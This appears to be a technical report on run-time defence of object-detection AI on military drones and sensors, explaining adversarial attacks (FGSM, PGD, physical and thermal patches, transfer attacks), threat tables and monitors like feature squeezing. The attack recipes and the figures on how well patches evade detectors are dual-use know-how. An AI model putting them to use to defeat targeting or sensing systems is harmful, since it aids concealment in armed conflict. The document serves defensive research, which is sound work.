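# Defending AI on Embedded Military Hardware Against Adversarial Attack at Run Time

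## AI on military platforms, how it is attacked, and what runtime assurance means

Military drones, ground robots and unattended sensors increasingly run AI models on onboard computers small enough to be powered by the platform's own battery. Most of these models recognise objects in camera images. An enemy may try to cause recognition errors by altering what the camera records, slowing the computer down, or tampering with the model. Run-time defence means whatever engineers can do about such attacks while the platform is operating, after training and testing.

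Some vehicles depend on their AI model much more than others. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, describes most of the drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine as far from autonomous and only as effective as their human pilots. Many have terminal guidance, which keeps a drone flying towards a target the pilot has already selected if the radio link drops, and one Ukrainian firm sells AI guidance modules at $300 per drone. Russia has probably gone further. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2U drones that found no components for operator control, but enough onboard computing to run perception and decision software. On such a drone, no pilot can correct the vision model's mistakes.

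### One camera frame, from sensor to decision

Suppose a small quadcopter uses one forward camera to look for vehicles. The numbers in this example are round ones, for illustration. The camera delivers 30 frames a second, which leaves 33 milliseconds per frame. Preprocessing shrinks each frame to 640 by 640 pixels and rescales its red, green and blue values to between 0 and 1, giving the model a list of 1,228,800 numbers. The object detector, a neural network, turns that list into a handful of boxes, each with a label and a confidence, such as "truck, 0.91". Running a trained model once on one input is called an inference. The software then discards every box with a confidence below a threshold, such as 0.5.

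A tracker compares the surviving boxes with those from earlier frames and identifies this truck as the same one, now slightly further left. Decision logic then uses the track to choose an action, such as following the truck, alerting an operator or turning away.

An attacker can remove the truck from everything downstream just by lowering the detector's confidence from 0.91 to 0.4. The tracker can bridge a missed frame or two, but not several seconds of missed frames.

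Real systems look much like this. The software company Scaleout reports that it ran a chain from detection to intercept entirely on board a drone in Sweden at −18 °C, using detectors from YOLO, a widely used family of fast object detectors, on a small NVIDIA computer. Very small drones use a shorter chain. Niculescu, Lamberti and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance*, flew a 27-gram quadcopter whose network outputs only a probability of collision and a steering angle, at up to 19 frames a second. Flying at 1.41 metres a second, it stopped 0.42 metres short of an obstacle that appeared 1.5 metres ahead. At that speed and 19 frames a second, the drone covers about 7 centimetres per frame, so a security check that doubled the time per frame would reduce the stopping margin from 42 centimetres to roughly 35.

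### The two classes of computer

Nearly every measurement of a defence in this field was made on a microcontroller, an embedded GPU board, or a desktop machine that no drone could carry. A microcontroller is a single chip that holds a processor and its memory. The larger embedded GPU board is a compact computer with a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most neural networks.

| | Microcontroller | Embedded GPU board |
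|---|---|---|
| Example | STM32F303RC | Jetson AGX Orin, 64 GB |
| Processor | one ARM Cortex-M4 core, 72 MHz | 12 CPU cores and a 2,048-core GPU |
| Working memory | up to 40 KB | 64 GB |
| Permanent storage | 256 KB | 64 GB, expandable |
| Power | under 1 W for the class | preset modes of 15, 30 and 50 W |

The microcontroller's memory and speed figures come from STMicroelectronics' product page for the *STM32F303RC*. At one byte per number, a single frame from the quadcopter above would be thirty times the size of the chip's working memory. The chip can still run useful models on small inputs. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026), which presents a method for detecting attacks from a chip's power draw, used it to run a network that sorts 32-by-32-pixel images into ten classes. The 1 W ceiling for deploying networks on such devices comes from Niculescu and colleagues. *Multi-primitive in-memory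 computing for Monte Carlo tree search* (2026) gives a lower figure for the whole class of controllers, under 100 milliwatts.

Bouhlal and Brust, in *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, ran their experiments at the German Aerospace Center on the GPU board in the right-hand column. The board's headline speed is 275 trillion operations a second, but its actual speed depends on its power mode. According to NVIDIA's guide to power settings, *Jetson Orin Nano Series, Jetson Orin NX Series, and Jetson AGX Orin*, the 15 W mode runs 4 CPU cores and three of the GPU's eight clusters, with the clusters at up to 408 MHz. The 50 W mode runs all 12 cores and all eight clusters, with the clusters at up to 816 MHz. Multiplying clusters by clock speed gives a bit over five times as much GPU capacity at 50 W as at 15 W. The GPU reaches its full 1.3 GHz only in a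 mode with no power cap. A timing reported for "a Jetson AGX Orin" is therefore hard to interpret without the power mode, because the same defence could run several times slower on the same board in a battery-saving mode.

Even 15 W is a lot for a small drone. Niculescu and colleagues estimate that electronics use about 5 to 15% of a drone's total power, which is 2.5 to 7.5 W for a half-kilogram drone drawing 50 W. A 50 W board would fit within that share only on a drone drawing at least 330 W, so the AGX Orin belongs on larger aircraft and ground vehicles. Smaller drones can carry the related Orin Nano, the board in Scaleout's drone, which NVIDIA rates at 7 to 25 W with at most 8 GB of memory. The newer Thor series has more memory and draws more power, listed in NVIDIA's *Jetson Modules* as 128 GB and 40 to 130 W.

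### Why the work stays on board

A remote server has none of these limits, but sending it camera images and waiting for the answer requires a communications link that an enemy can jam. Electronic warfare is a primary countermeasure against drones in Ukraine, where jammers block GPS signals and cut the radio connection between drone and pilot. Steckler reports that a growing number of drones there trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot for this reason. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to assume that connectivity will be poor or nonexistent in most future operations.

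*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a trade-off between a model's capability and its reliance on communication links. The most sophisticated models will probably need computing power from outside the drone, over links that an enemy can jam or exploit. Smaller models don't need the link but can do less. GovAI expects militaries to combine the two approaches, with the more sophisticated autonomy running first on remote computers and on small numbers of large, expensive vehicles, while mass-produced drones use more limited models.

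GovAI also estimates that, if current hardware limits and trends in model efficiency hold, systems as capable as today's frontier AI will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years. That estimate concerns memory, and speed is a separate obstacle. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026), the fastest text-generating model on a small board took about four seconds per drone decision and another took about seventeen. *Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (2026) measured a model that answers questions about images. Splitting the work between drone and server cut computing time to about 2.1 seconds, 24% less than running everything on board, and running everything in the cloud was much faster still. Using a server is therefore attractive wherever the link can be trusted.

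For now, most drones run only a narrow, fast detector. Steckler estimates that the best detectors for onboard hardware perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Because of jamming, any check on the model also has to run on the same small computer and cannot count on asking a person for help.

The hardware offers little secrecy either, because an enemy can buy the same board and rehearse an attack on it. GovAI notes that Jetsons are the most widely fielded chips of their kind, and China and Russia use them too.

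### Adversarial examples

Decoys and concealment are old ways of fooling a camera. Russian and Ukrainian forces put out inflatable and plywood decoys, and US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes. A good decoy would also fool a human observer. Adversarial examples are a narrower category. They are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output, often through changes too slight for a person to notice. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to an input $x$ to get $x' = x + \delta$, choosing $\delta$ so that the model $F$ gives a different answer, $F(x') \neq F(x)$.

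The simplest recipe is the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), due to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(F(x), y)\right)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows how the loss would change if each pixel value increased slightly. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient and moves every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. To force a particular wrong label, the attacker replaces $y$ with that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

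A toy model shows why this works. Suppose a detector looks at a grey image of 20 by 20 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and computes a weighted sum:

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{400}x_{400} + b$$

A positive $s$ means "truck". Suppose every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and a clean picture of a truck scores +0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, about 5 steps on the usual 255-step grey scale, FGSM darkens each pixel that has a positive weight and brightens each pixel that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, but 400 of them lower it by 0.8. The score falls to −0.3, and the detector reports no truck.

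Random noise of the same size would barely change the score. If each pixel went up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.04 (the square root of 400, times 0.002). The attacker's advantage over noise is a factor of 20 in this example, and it grows with the number of inputs, of which the quadcopter's detector has more than a million. Over steps this small, a deep network often behaves enough like a weighted sum for the changes to add up in the same way.

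Where the network does curve, one big step can overshoot. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made the standard stronger attack, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_{x_t} L(F(x_t), y)\right)\right)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection, which after each step clips every pixel value back to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Bouhlal and Brust used five steps of 0.05 with a limit of 0.1, so without clipping a pixel could have changed by 0.25. On the toy detector, PGD would gain nothing over FGSM, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the same everywhere. The third attack common in this literature, Carlini-Wagner, searches for the smallest change that still produces a wrong answer. It minimises the size of the change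 plus a penalty that applies as long as the model remains correct. It takes much more computation than FGSM and PGD, and can get past defences that stop them.

Bouhlal and Brust tried FGSM and PGD on a model that marks ships in satellite images. They tuned each attack so that people would have trouble telling the altered images from the originals. With FGSM at an $\epsilon$ of 0.02, the same as in the toy example, the model missed a ship that it had marked correctly in the clean image.

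In their basic form, all three methods need the model's gradients, so they are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's structure and weights. A black-box attacker has neither, but Paul and Zuzak describe how one can send the device many inputs, record its outputs, train a substitute model on them, and then run a white-box attack on the substitute in the hope that the result also fools the original. A harder problem for the attacker is that the formulas edit pixel values directly, and an enemy on the ground has no access to those. The enemy has to change the scene in front of the lens instead, for instance with an adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern that makes a vision model err.

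### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance means watching a system while it operates and switching to a trusted fallback when it leaves safe limits. A monitor examines the input, the model or the hardware and scores how abnormal it looks. A decision rule compares the score with a threshold, for each frame or over several frames. If the rule is triggered, a simpler fallback behaviour takes over, such as holding position or climbing away, and the monitor keeps running so that normal operation can resume later. On the quadcopter, a monitor might detect that a frame's fine texture looks unlike ordinary camera images, and the decision rule might then keep the drone from acting on that frame's detections.

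Paul and Zuzak distinguish two ways to run a monitor. In gated mode, the device withholds each prediction until it passes the monitor's check. In passive mode, the device releases the prediction immediately and runs the check alongside. Gating delays every frame by the full duration of the check. Passive mode adds almost no delay, but the vehicle may briefly act on a bad prediction before the check finishes.

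Testing before deployment measures how often a model fails on inputs that the testers chose. An enemy chooses inputs afterwards and looks for ones the testers missed, so a model that is right on 99% of test images may be wrong on every image of one specially painted truck. Test accuracy also doesn't show whether the model is wrong about the frame a drone is processing in flight, which is what the monitor has to detect. Testing is still necessary, because the monitor and the fallback can also fail and need to be tested.

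Civilian systems often have an easier fallback. Steckler points out that Waymo's driverless cars still rely on remote operators to instruct them in difficult situations. A jammed drone cannot contact an operator, so its fallback has to work without one.

### Measuring a monitor

A monitor can miss an attack or raise a false alarm, and moving its threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose a monitor gives four harmless frames the scores 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four attacked frames the scores 4, 5, 7 and 8, where higher means more suspicious. With the threshold at 3.5, it catches all four attacks but also flags one of the four harmless frames, a false-alarm rate of 25%. With the threshold at 6.5, it raises no false alarms but catches only two of the four attacks.

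The AUC (area under the curve) measures the monitor's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The frames above make 16 such pairs, and the attacked frame scores higher in 14 of them. In the other two, attacked frames scoring 4 and 5 fall below the harmless frame scoring 6. The AUC is therefore 14/16, or 0.875. Perfect separation gives 1.0, and guessing gives 0.5.

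Bouhlal and Brust's results on the Jetson fall at both ends of that scale. Against FGSM, a detector using features of the image itself caught 2,994 of 3,000 attacked images and flagged 14 of 3,000 clean ones, for an AUC that rounds to 1.000. A detector using the board's temperature, power and load readings caught 1,430 of the attacked images and flagged 1,458 of the clean ones, for an AUC of 0.493, which is no better than chance. Even the image detector's false-alarm rate of about 0.5% would mean about eight false alarms a minute at 30 frames a second, if every flagged frame raised one. Bouhlal and Brust also trained a separate detector for each attack and tested it on new examples of the same attack at the same settings. The AUC therefore does not show how the detector would perform against an adaptive attack, which an enemy designs with knowledge of the defence.

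## Deciding which attacks the system must withstand

A small battery-powered computer cannot run every defence that researchers have proposed, so an engineer has to choose which attacks to defend against for a particular vehicle and mission. Engineers usually do this with a threat model, a written list of plausible attackers that records what each one can access, what they know about the AI model and what they want to happen.

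Anyone who can paint a truck can change what a drone's camera sees. To blind the camera, an attacker needs a line of sight to it and must aim with some accuracy. A jammer can cut the radio link from a distance. An attacker can also get in through the software supply, meaning the model files, libraries and updates, before the vehicle leaves its depot. An enemy who captures a device can copy or alter the model stored on it.

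An attacker may know nothing about the model or have a complete copy of it. Most real attackers probably fall somewhere in between. For example, they might know that a drone runs some version of YOLO but not have its weights.

The attacker may want a missed target, a false target, a slow or dead computer, or a stolen model. It helps to base the list of aims on what the vehicle does, because a small error in the model can have a large effect on the vehicle. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacked drones that follow a person at a fixed distance. Such a drone judges distance by the height of the box its tracker draws around the person. If the box is 100 pixels high at 10 metres and a pattern makes the tracker report half the true height, the drone flies closer until the reported height is 100 pixels again, at 5 metres. Xie and colleagues printed their pattern on an umbrella and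 drew drones close enough to be caught in a net or made to crash. With full knowledge of the tracker they succeeded every time, and the attack also worked on three commercial drones whose software they had not seen. They mainly studied tracking within 20 metres.

*A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) turns threat modelling into a procedure for a red team, a group that plays the attacker. The team agrees the scope and rules with the system's owner, gathers intelligence and builds the threat model. It then tries the attacks and ranks them by how easy they are, what the attacker gains and what effect they have. The team reports the weaknesses with suggested remedies, and tests again after the owner has made changes.

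Walter and colleagues applied the procedure to Bauza, an uncrewed Royal Navy test vessel at the University of Plymouth that supports anti-submarine work, and found weaknesses ranging from poisoned training data to adversarial patches. They tested attacks on the collision model at sea, using a mock-up of Bauza's software on a separate boat, which lowered the risk of serious damage. Testing on the water mattered because changing light, reflections and other vessels strongly affect whether an attack works. Bauza's satellite link can drop out for long periods, and the vessel must then drift or continue with no operator in control. An assessor should therefore judge how much harm each attack could do while the link is down and nobody can correct the model.

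### RAND's feasibility study

How well such attacks work outside the laboratory is disputed. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues were sceptical in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report for the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation. They imagined the US military using cameras, radar and intercepted speech to search for a valuable enemy vehicle while the enemy tried to hide it. They left out decoys. They also left out attackers who edit sensor data inside a US network, because an intruder with that much access could do more damage in other ways.

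For the camera test, a drone filmed a Jeep with and without printed patches from heights of up to 400 feet. The team had full access to the three detectors it attacked. Pasting the patches into images digitally reduced detection rates to nearly zero. The printed patches disrupted detection at about 100 feet (30 metres), where a detector might identify the Jeep as two separate objects. Above that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, and the effect disappeared. The test itself was limited because none of the detectors had a "Jeep" category, two had not been trained on desert scenes, and one often misclassified the Jeep as a building even without a patch.

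Height matters so much because a patch spans fewer pixels when the camera is higher. Suppose a camera with a 60-degree field of view looks straight down, and software shrinks each frame to 640 pixels across. From 30 metres, the frame covers about 35 metres of ground, and a patch 1.2 metres wide spans about 22 pixels. From 100 metres, the same patch spans fewer than seven pixels, enough for a few coloured blobs. A zoom lens gives the detector a better view of both the vehicle and the patch.

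Zhang and colleagues argued that a patch that worked in 99% of frames would still fail to hide a moving vehicle. At 30 frames a second, the detector would recognise the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, which they considered enough to build a track. That figure assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, which is doubtful because neighbouring frames show the same patch from almost the same angle in the same light. The misses are therefore likely to come in long runs. A simple tracker that can bridge only a missed frame or two would also gain little from one detection every 3.3 seconds.

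The radar test used simulated corner reflectors, metal shapes about a foot wide that show up as bright spots. Putting one on each vehicle lowered the detector's mean average precision, a score for finding objects and naming them correctly, from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought the score back up to 56%.

For speech, the team compared the Carlini-Wagner attack with simpler ways of degrading a recording. Software that identified Mandarin speakers was right 82% of the time on clean audio. Its accuracy fell to 70% under the adversarial attack, 56% with plain static, and 32% with a reduced sampling rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the attack's inventors designed it to fool transcription software. The attack worked on transcription every time when the team fed the audio in digitally, but failed when they played it into a microphone and sent it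 by radio.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because cheaper and more practical methods usually exist. They recommend asking whether the enemy wants to interfere with a given mission, what it could plausibly do to the model's outputs, how much that would cost, and how the defender could respond and at what cost.

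### Physical tests at drone height

Part of that conclusion depends on the type of aircraft. Zhang and colleagues estimated that an enemy would need patches the size of football fields against surveillance from as high as 25,000 feet and as far away as 250 kilometres, but a small drone flies much lower.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared patch positions against a YOLOv3 car detector. In digital tests, strips laid on the ground around the car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence by 86%, against 73% for a patch on the roof. Outdoors, the roof patch worked better. Viewed from a height of about 40 metres, a roof patch of roughly 1.2 by 0.8 metres cut the average confidence score by 66% to 80%, while the ground strips cut it by 57% in one case and 25% in another. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in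 placing the strips spoil their effect, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

They credit these outdoor figures to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the figures are no newer than RAND's, but they do show patches having an effect above RAND's 30-metre limit. From 60 metres, the roof patches lowered the score to 21%, 51% and 75% of normal, depending on the car and the lighting. If the normal score is 0.9, software with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the car at 21% of normal (0.19) but still detect it at 75% (0.68).

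In *CDUPatch*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report success from even greater heights. Three of the four authors work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. They put a 1.2-metre-square foam board on a car roof and filmed it with commercial drones carrying both visible-light and thermal cameras. They report that three such patches worked at distances from 10 or 20 metres up to 90 or 100 metres. Much of the outdoor evidence consists of example images, so it is unclear how often the patches would work over many flights.

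The patch affects the thermal camera because some colours absorb more sunlight than others and become warmer. In the model that Long and colleagues use, a surface warms until the extra heat it gives off balances the sunlight it takes in:

$$\alpha G = \varepsilon \sigma \left(T^4 - T_0^4\right)$$

Here $T$ is the surface temperature, $T_0$ is the temperature of the surroundings, and $\alpha$ is the share of sunlight the colour absorbs, about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white. $G$ is the strength of the sunlight, $\varepsilon$ measures how readily the material radiates heat, and $\sigma$ is a physical constant. After dark, $G$ is zero, so the formula gives $T = T_0$ for every colour. The thermal part of the attack should therefore fade at night, when a drone most needs its thermal camera.

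Visible-light patterns do not work against thermal sensors, according to *AdvDyn* (2026), because those sensors record emitted heat, not surface colour. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) lists attacks designed for heat, such as boards fitted with small bulbs and clothing made from insulating material. A cold patch in *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) succeeded in 92.59% of physical tests against pedestrian detectors. The patch relies on smooth thermal shapes rather than fine texture, and these shapes should remain distinct at distances that blur a detailed pattern.

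These results weaken RAND's recommendation to combine different sensors. Zhang and colleagues gave that advice partly because each attack at the time fooled only one kind of sensor. A single attack may now fool both a visible-light camera and a thermal camera in daylight. The argument still holds for radar, which a printed board would not fool.

A "physical" test in this literature can be far from field conditions. The real-world tests in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used model cars at 1:24 scale. For *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) printed an adversarial pattern on a T-shirt and trousers and filmed the wearer from a drone, but they had optimised the pattern for camera elevations of 2 to 18 degrees, which suits a drone looking across a field but not one looking straight down. An assessor should compare the height, angle,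 lens and time of day of any such test with those of the planned mission before relying on its success rate.

### When an attack on one model works on another

An attacker without the target model relies on transfer, in which a pattern built on a substitute model also fools the target. The toy detector from the previous section, with its 400 weights of +0.1 or −0.1, shows what transfer depends on.

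Suppose the enemy runs FGSM on a substitute with weights of the same size. Each pixel change lowers the real detector's score by 0.002 if the two models' weights for that pixel have the same sign, and raises it by 0.002 if they don't. To push the score from +0.5 to below zero, matches must outnumber mismatches by more than 250, so the signs must match on more than 325 of the 400 pixels. If the enemy can change each pixel by 0.04 instead of 0.02, 263 matches are enough. Attacks therefore transfer more easily when the two models rely on similar features or when the enemy can make bigger changes. A painted patch does not have to be subtle, which helps it transfer.

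Zhang and colleagues measured how much inside knowledge helps an attacker. They used FGSM to attack a small image classifier under different assumptions about what the attacker knew. The classifier was right 73% of the time on clean images.

| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its training data and architecture | 10% |
| Its architecture only | 15% |
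| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Guessing among ten classes would score about 10%, so even the ignorant attacker made this classifier useless. The test conditions favored that attacker, who could change every pixel and drew training images from the same public collection as the defender. Blurring the attacker's training images to imitate a different camera raised the classifier's accuracy under attack by only 2 percentage points.

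Attacks transfer less reliably between detectors. In drone images of vehicles, Long and colleagues' patches suppressed 58 to 70% of detections by the model they were built on, and 45 to 57% by other models. All four detectors had trained on the same drone images, which probably helped the patches transfer. Yan and colleagues found much larger differences. A clothing pattern built on the detector Faster R-CNN hid the wearer from that detector 93% of the time, from YOLOv8 66% and from YOLOv3 40%. A pattern built on YOLOv8 worked 67% of the time on YOLOv8 itself, but only 14% on YOLOv9 and 79% on Mask R-CNN, which belongs to a different family.

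A shared name is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack will transfer. To measure transfer, an assessor has to build patches on several public detectors that an enemy might use, try each patch on the fielded model, and record the worst result. Secrecy still has some value, and Zhang and colleagues put the model's parameters and training data first among the things to protect.

They also tested keeping spare models in reserve, so that the defender could replace a stolen one. Splitting the training data among three models left each only 10 to 12% accurate under the black-box attack, compared with 18% for one model trained on all the data. At least with limited data, keeping spares weakened the defense more than it helped.

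### Cheap deception or tailored patterns

The war in Ukraine suggests that enemies will use adversarial patterns, including ones that don't require a copy of the model they target. Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks* (2026) that Russia has painted military vehicles in bold stripes, like the dazzle camouflage of First World War ships, to confuse AI-assisted Ukrainian drones. Russia had earlier covered aircraft with tyres to confuse missiles that match images, according to TWZ's *Russian trucks get dazzle paint to throw off AI enabled drones*.

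In *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), from the Radionavigation Laboratory (RNL) at the University of Texas, Todd Humphreys explains that striped trucks look unlike the classifier's training images. He expects any particular paint job to work only briefly, until the defender retrains on thousands of images of painted vehicles. It is unclear how well the stripes work in the meantime. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says this depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, and on whether the drones also carry thermal cameras. RNL's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) points out that remote pilots still fly the drones, and a person can recognise a striped truck.

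Decoys are cheap as well. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) puts the price of Russia's unarmed decoy drones at under $10,000 each and cites media reports that they made up half of some swarms. A Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. Maurin runs a company that develops decoys, and he says he has not observed the effect he proposes they would have on automated classifiers.

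Tailored attacks are worth taking seriously partly because an enemy can get access to the model. Xie and colleagues note that an attacker can buy the same drone and reverse-engineer its tracking model. In a war, the enemy can also recover one from the battlefield. If the detector is based on a public YOLO model, they can start developing an attack without a captured drone. Most of the effort goes into working out the pattern, which has to be done only once per model. After that, each copy is a printed board or sheet. Armies already buy patterned camouflage, so an adversarial pattern might add little to the price. It need not look strange either. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) builds patterns from a fixed palette of colours to stay close to existing camouflage design.

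A fair test would compare an optimised pattern with a plain covering of the same size, and the existing comparisons disagree. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, the detector's average precision fell from 56% to 20% with a random patch on the roof and to 6% with an optimised one, so covering the roof accounted for most of the drop. Long and colleagues found that single-colour boards fooled the visible-light detector no more than 6% of the time, compared with 72% for their optimised patch.

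On present evidence, defensive resources should go first to countering paint, nets, decoys and jamming, because an enemy can use them without studying the model. Patterns tailored to fool the model are a smaller threat today, but that threat is growing because cheap drones fly low and some already operate without a pilot to notice mistakes.

### A worked threat table

The table below applies this reasoning to two invented systems, a drone and a ground sensor. The drone scouts roads by day from a height of 80 metres. It uses a detector adapted from a public YOLO model and sends its findings to an operator whenever the link allows. The ground sensor is a microcontroller with a small camera, hidden beside a track for several weeks. It reports passing vehicles by radio.

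Each cell shows likelihood multiplied by harm. Likelihood runs from 1, for an attack that would be a surprise, to 5, for an attack to be expected on most missions. Harm runs from 1, for a nuisance, to 5, for a system that works in the enemy's favour. The scores are judgements, and another assessor could reasonably change most of them by a point.

| Threat | What the attacker reaches | Knowledge of the model needed | Aim | Drone | Ground sensor |
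|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets, paint and other concealment | Scene | None | Missed target | 5 × 3 = 15 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Capture of the device | Device | None beforehand | Stolen or altered model | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Jamming | Radio link | None | Isolated system | 5 × 2 = 10 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Decoys | Scene | None | False target | 4 × 2 = 8 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Tailored adversarial patch | Scene | A copy or a similar public model | Missed target | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
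| Corrupted model or update | Software supply | Some | Any | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Blinding the camera | Sensor | None | Missed target | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Inputs that slow the model or drain the battery | Scene | Some | Slow or dead system | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

Capture is the highest-ranked threat to the ground sensor because nobody guards it. An enemy who finds the sensor could change the model's stored weights and put the sensor back, and it would then send false reports that its owners trust. Jamming does less harm to the drone than to the sensor, because the drone can carry its data back while the sensor can report only by radio.

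A fixed sensor is easier to attack with a patch than the drone is in one respect, because the distance and angle between sensor and patch hardly change. But an enemy who knows where the sensor is can cover the lens or remove the sensor, so the patch still gets a low score. On the drone, the patch does more harm than ordinary concealment, because one successful design could hide vehicles from every drone running the same model.

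Multiplying likelihood by harm can make a rare disaster look unimportant. A corrupted update scores only 5, yet it could disable a whole fleet at once, so it makes sense to require some defence against any threat with a harm of 5, however unlikely. The scores also need revising as circumstances change. If one of these drones goes missing intact, the likelihood of a tailored patch might rise from 2 to 4, which would raise the patch's score to 16, the highest in the drone's column.

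## Checking inputs and the model's internal signals

Software monitors mainly address the tailored adversarial patch in the table above, though some also help against paint and decoys. They run on the vehicle's existing computer, so they compete with the object detector for processor time. Monitors can rerun the model on a simplified copy of the frame, inspect the model's internal signals, search the frame for regions that look like a patch, or check whether successive frames and different sensors agree.

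### Comparing two copies of a frame

Adversarial changes are often fragile. Smoothing an image slightly, or using fewer colours, can undo the change while leaving the truck recognisable. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, turned this into a monitor. The software runs the model on the original frame and again on a simplified, or "squeezed", copy. It then adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of class probabilities:

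$$\text{score} = \lVert g(x) - g(x_{\text{squeezed}}) \rVert_1$$

Here $g(x)$ is the model's list of probabilities for image $x$. The score ranges from 0, when the outputs are identical, to 2, when the model is certain of one class for the original and a different class for the copy. Suppose the model gives "truck" a probability of 0.1 in the original and 0.8 in the copy, with the rest going to "no truck". The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Xu and colleagues used a threshold of about 1.2 for photographs, so this image would raise an alarm. They set each threshold using only clean images, so that no more than 5% of those images scored above it.

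The toy detector with 400 weights shows how smoothing exposes an attack. FGSM moved its score from +0.5 to −0.3 by changing each pixel by 0.02. Suppose the squeezer makes a copy of the attacked image in which each 2-by-2 block of pixels is replaced by its average. Suppose also that the truck consists of even grey areas, which averaging doesn't change, and that neighbouring weights have unrelated signs. Some of the attacker's changes within a block are then positive and others negative, so averaging cancels most of them. About a quarter of their effect survives, which lowers the copy's score by 0.2 instead of 0.8. The attacked image scores −0.3 (no truck), but the smoothed copy scores +0.3 (truck).

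Rounding is less reliable. To reduce a pixel value to 3 bits, software multiplies it by 7, rounds to a whole number and divides by 7. Values of 0.60 and 0.62 both become 0.57, so a change of 0.02 disappears. But 0.63 becomes 0.57 while 0.65 becomes 0.71, so the same change grows to 0.14. Rounding works best when most pixels are far from a rounding border, as in black ink on white paper. On handwritten digits, rounding every pixel to black or white raised the model's accuracy from 0% to 100% against one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. On small colour photographs, the model classified 77% of attacked images correctly after smoothing, compared with 45% after rounding to 4 bits.

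Xu and colleagues got their best results by using several squeezers and keeping the highest score. On larger photographs, three squeezers caught 86% of successful attacks with a false-alarm rate of 8%. They caught only 43% of FGSM attacks, possibly because FGSM makes larger changes than the more refined methods. Patches change the pixels they cover even more. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) tested a single smoothing squeezer on small images with patches. It caught 57% of the patched images and, judging by its overall accuracy, also flagged about a fifth of the clean ones.

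Each squeezer requires one more inference, plus a little time for filtering. If a detector takes 12 of the 33 milliseconds available per frame, it has time to process the original image and one squeezed copy (24 milliseconds of inference), but not three squeezed copies (48 milliseconds). Xu and colleagues tested only classifiers, which give one list of probabilities per image. An object detector produces a set of boxes, so the software would also have to match the boxes from the original and squeezed images before comparing their confidences.

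### Reading the values inside the model

Each layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. An adversarial image may look normal to a person and still produce activations unlike those of any clean image. Activation monitoring checks for this difference and needs no second inference, because the model has already computed the activations.

Before deployment, an engineer picks a layer, runs clean images through the model and records the average activations for each class, along with how the values vary together. During operation, the monitor measures how far the new activations are from each class average. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which Kaul and colleagues write as

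$$M_c(x) = \left(f(x) - \mu_c\right)^T \Sigma^{-1} \left(f(x) - \mu_c\right)$$

The list of activations for image $x$ is $f(x)$, the average for class $c$ is $\mu_c$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the activations vary and which ones rise and fall together. The monitor raises an alarm if the smallest distance to any class exceeds a threshold.

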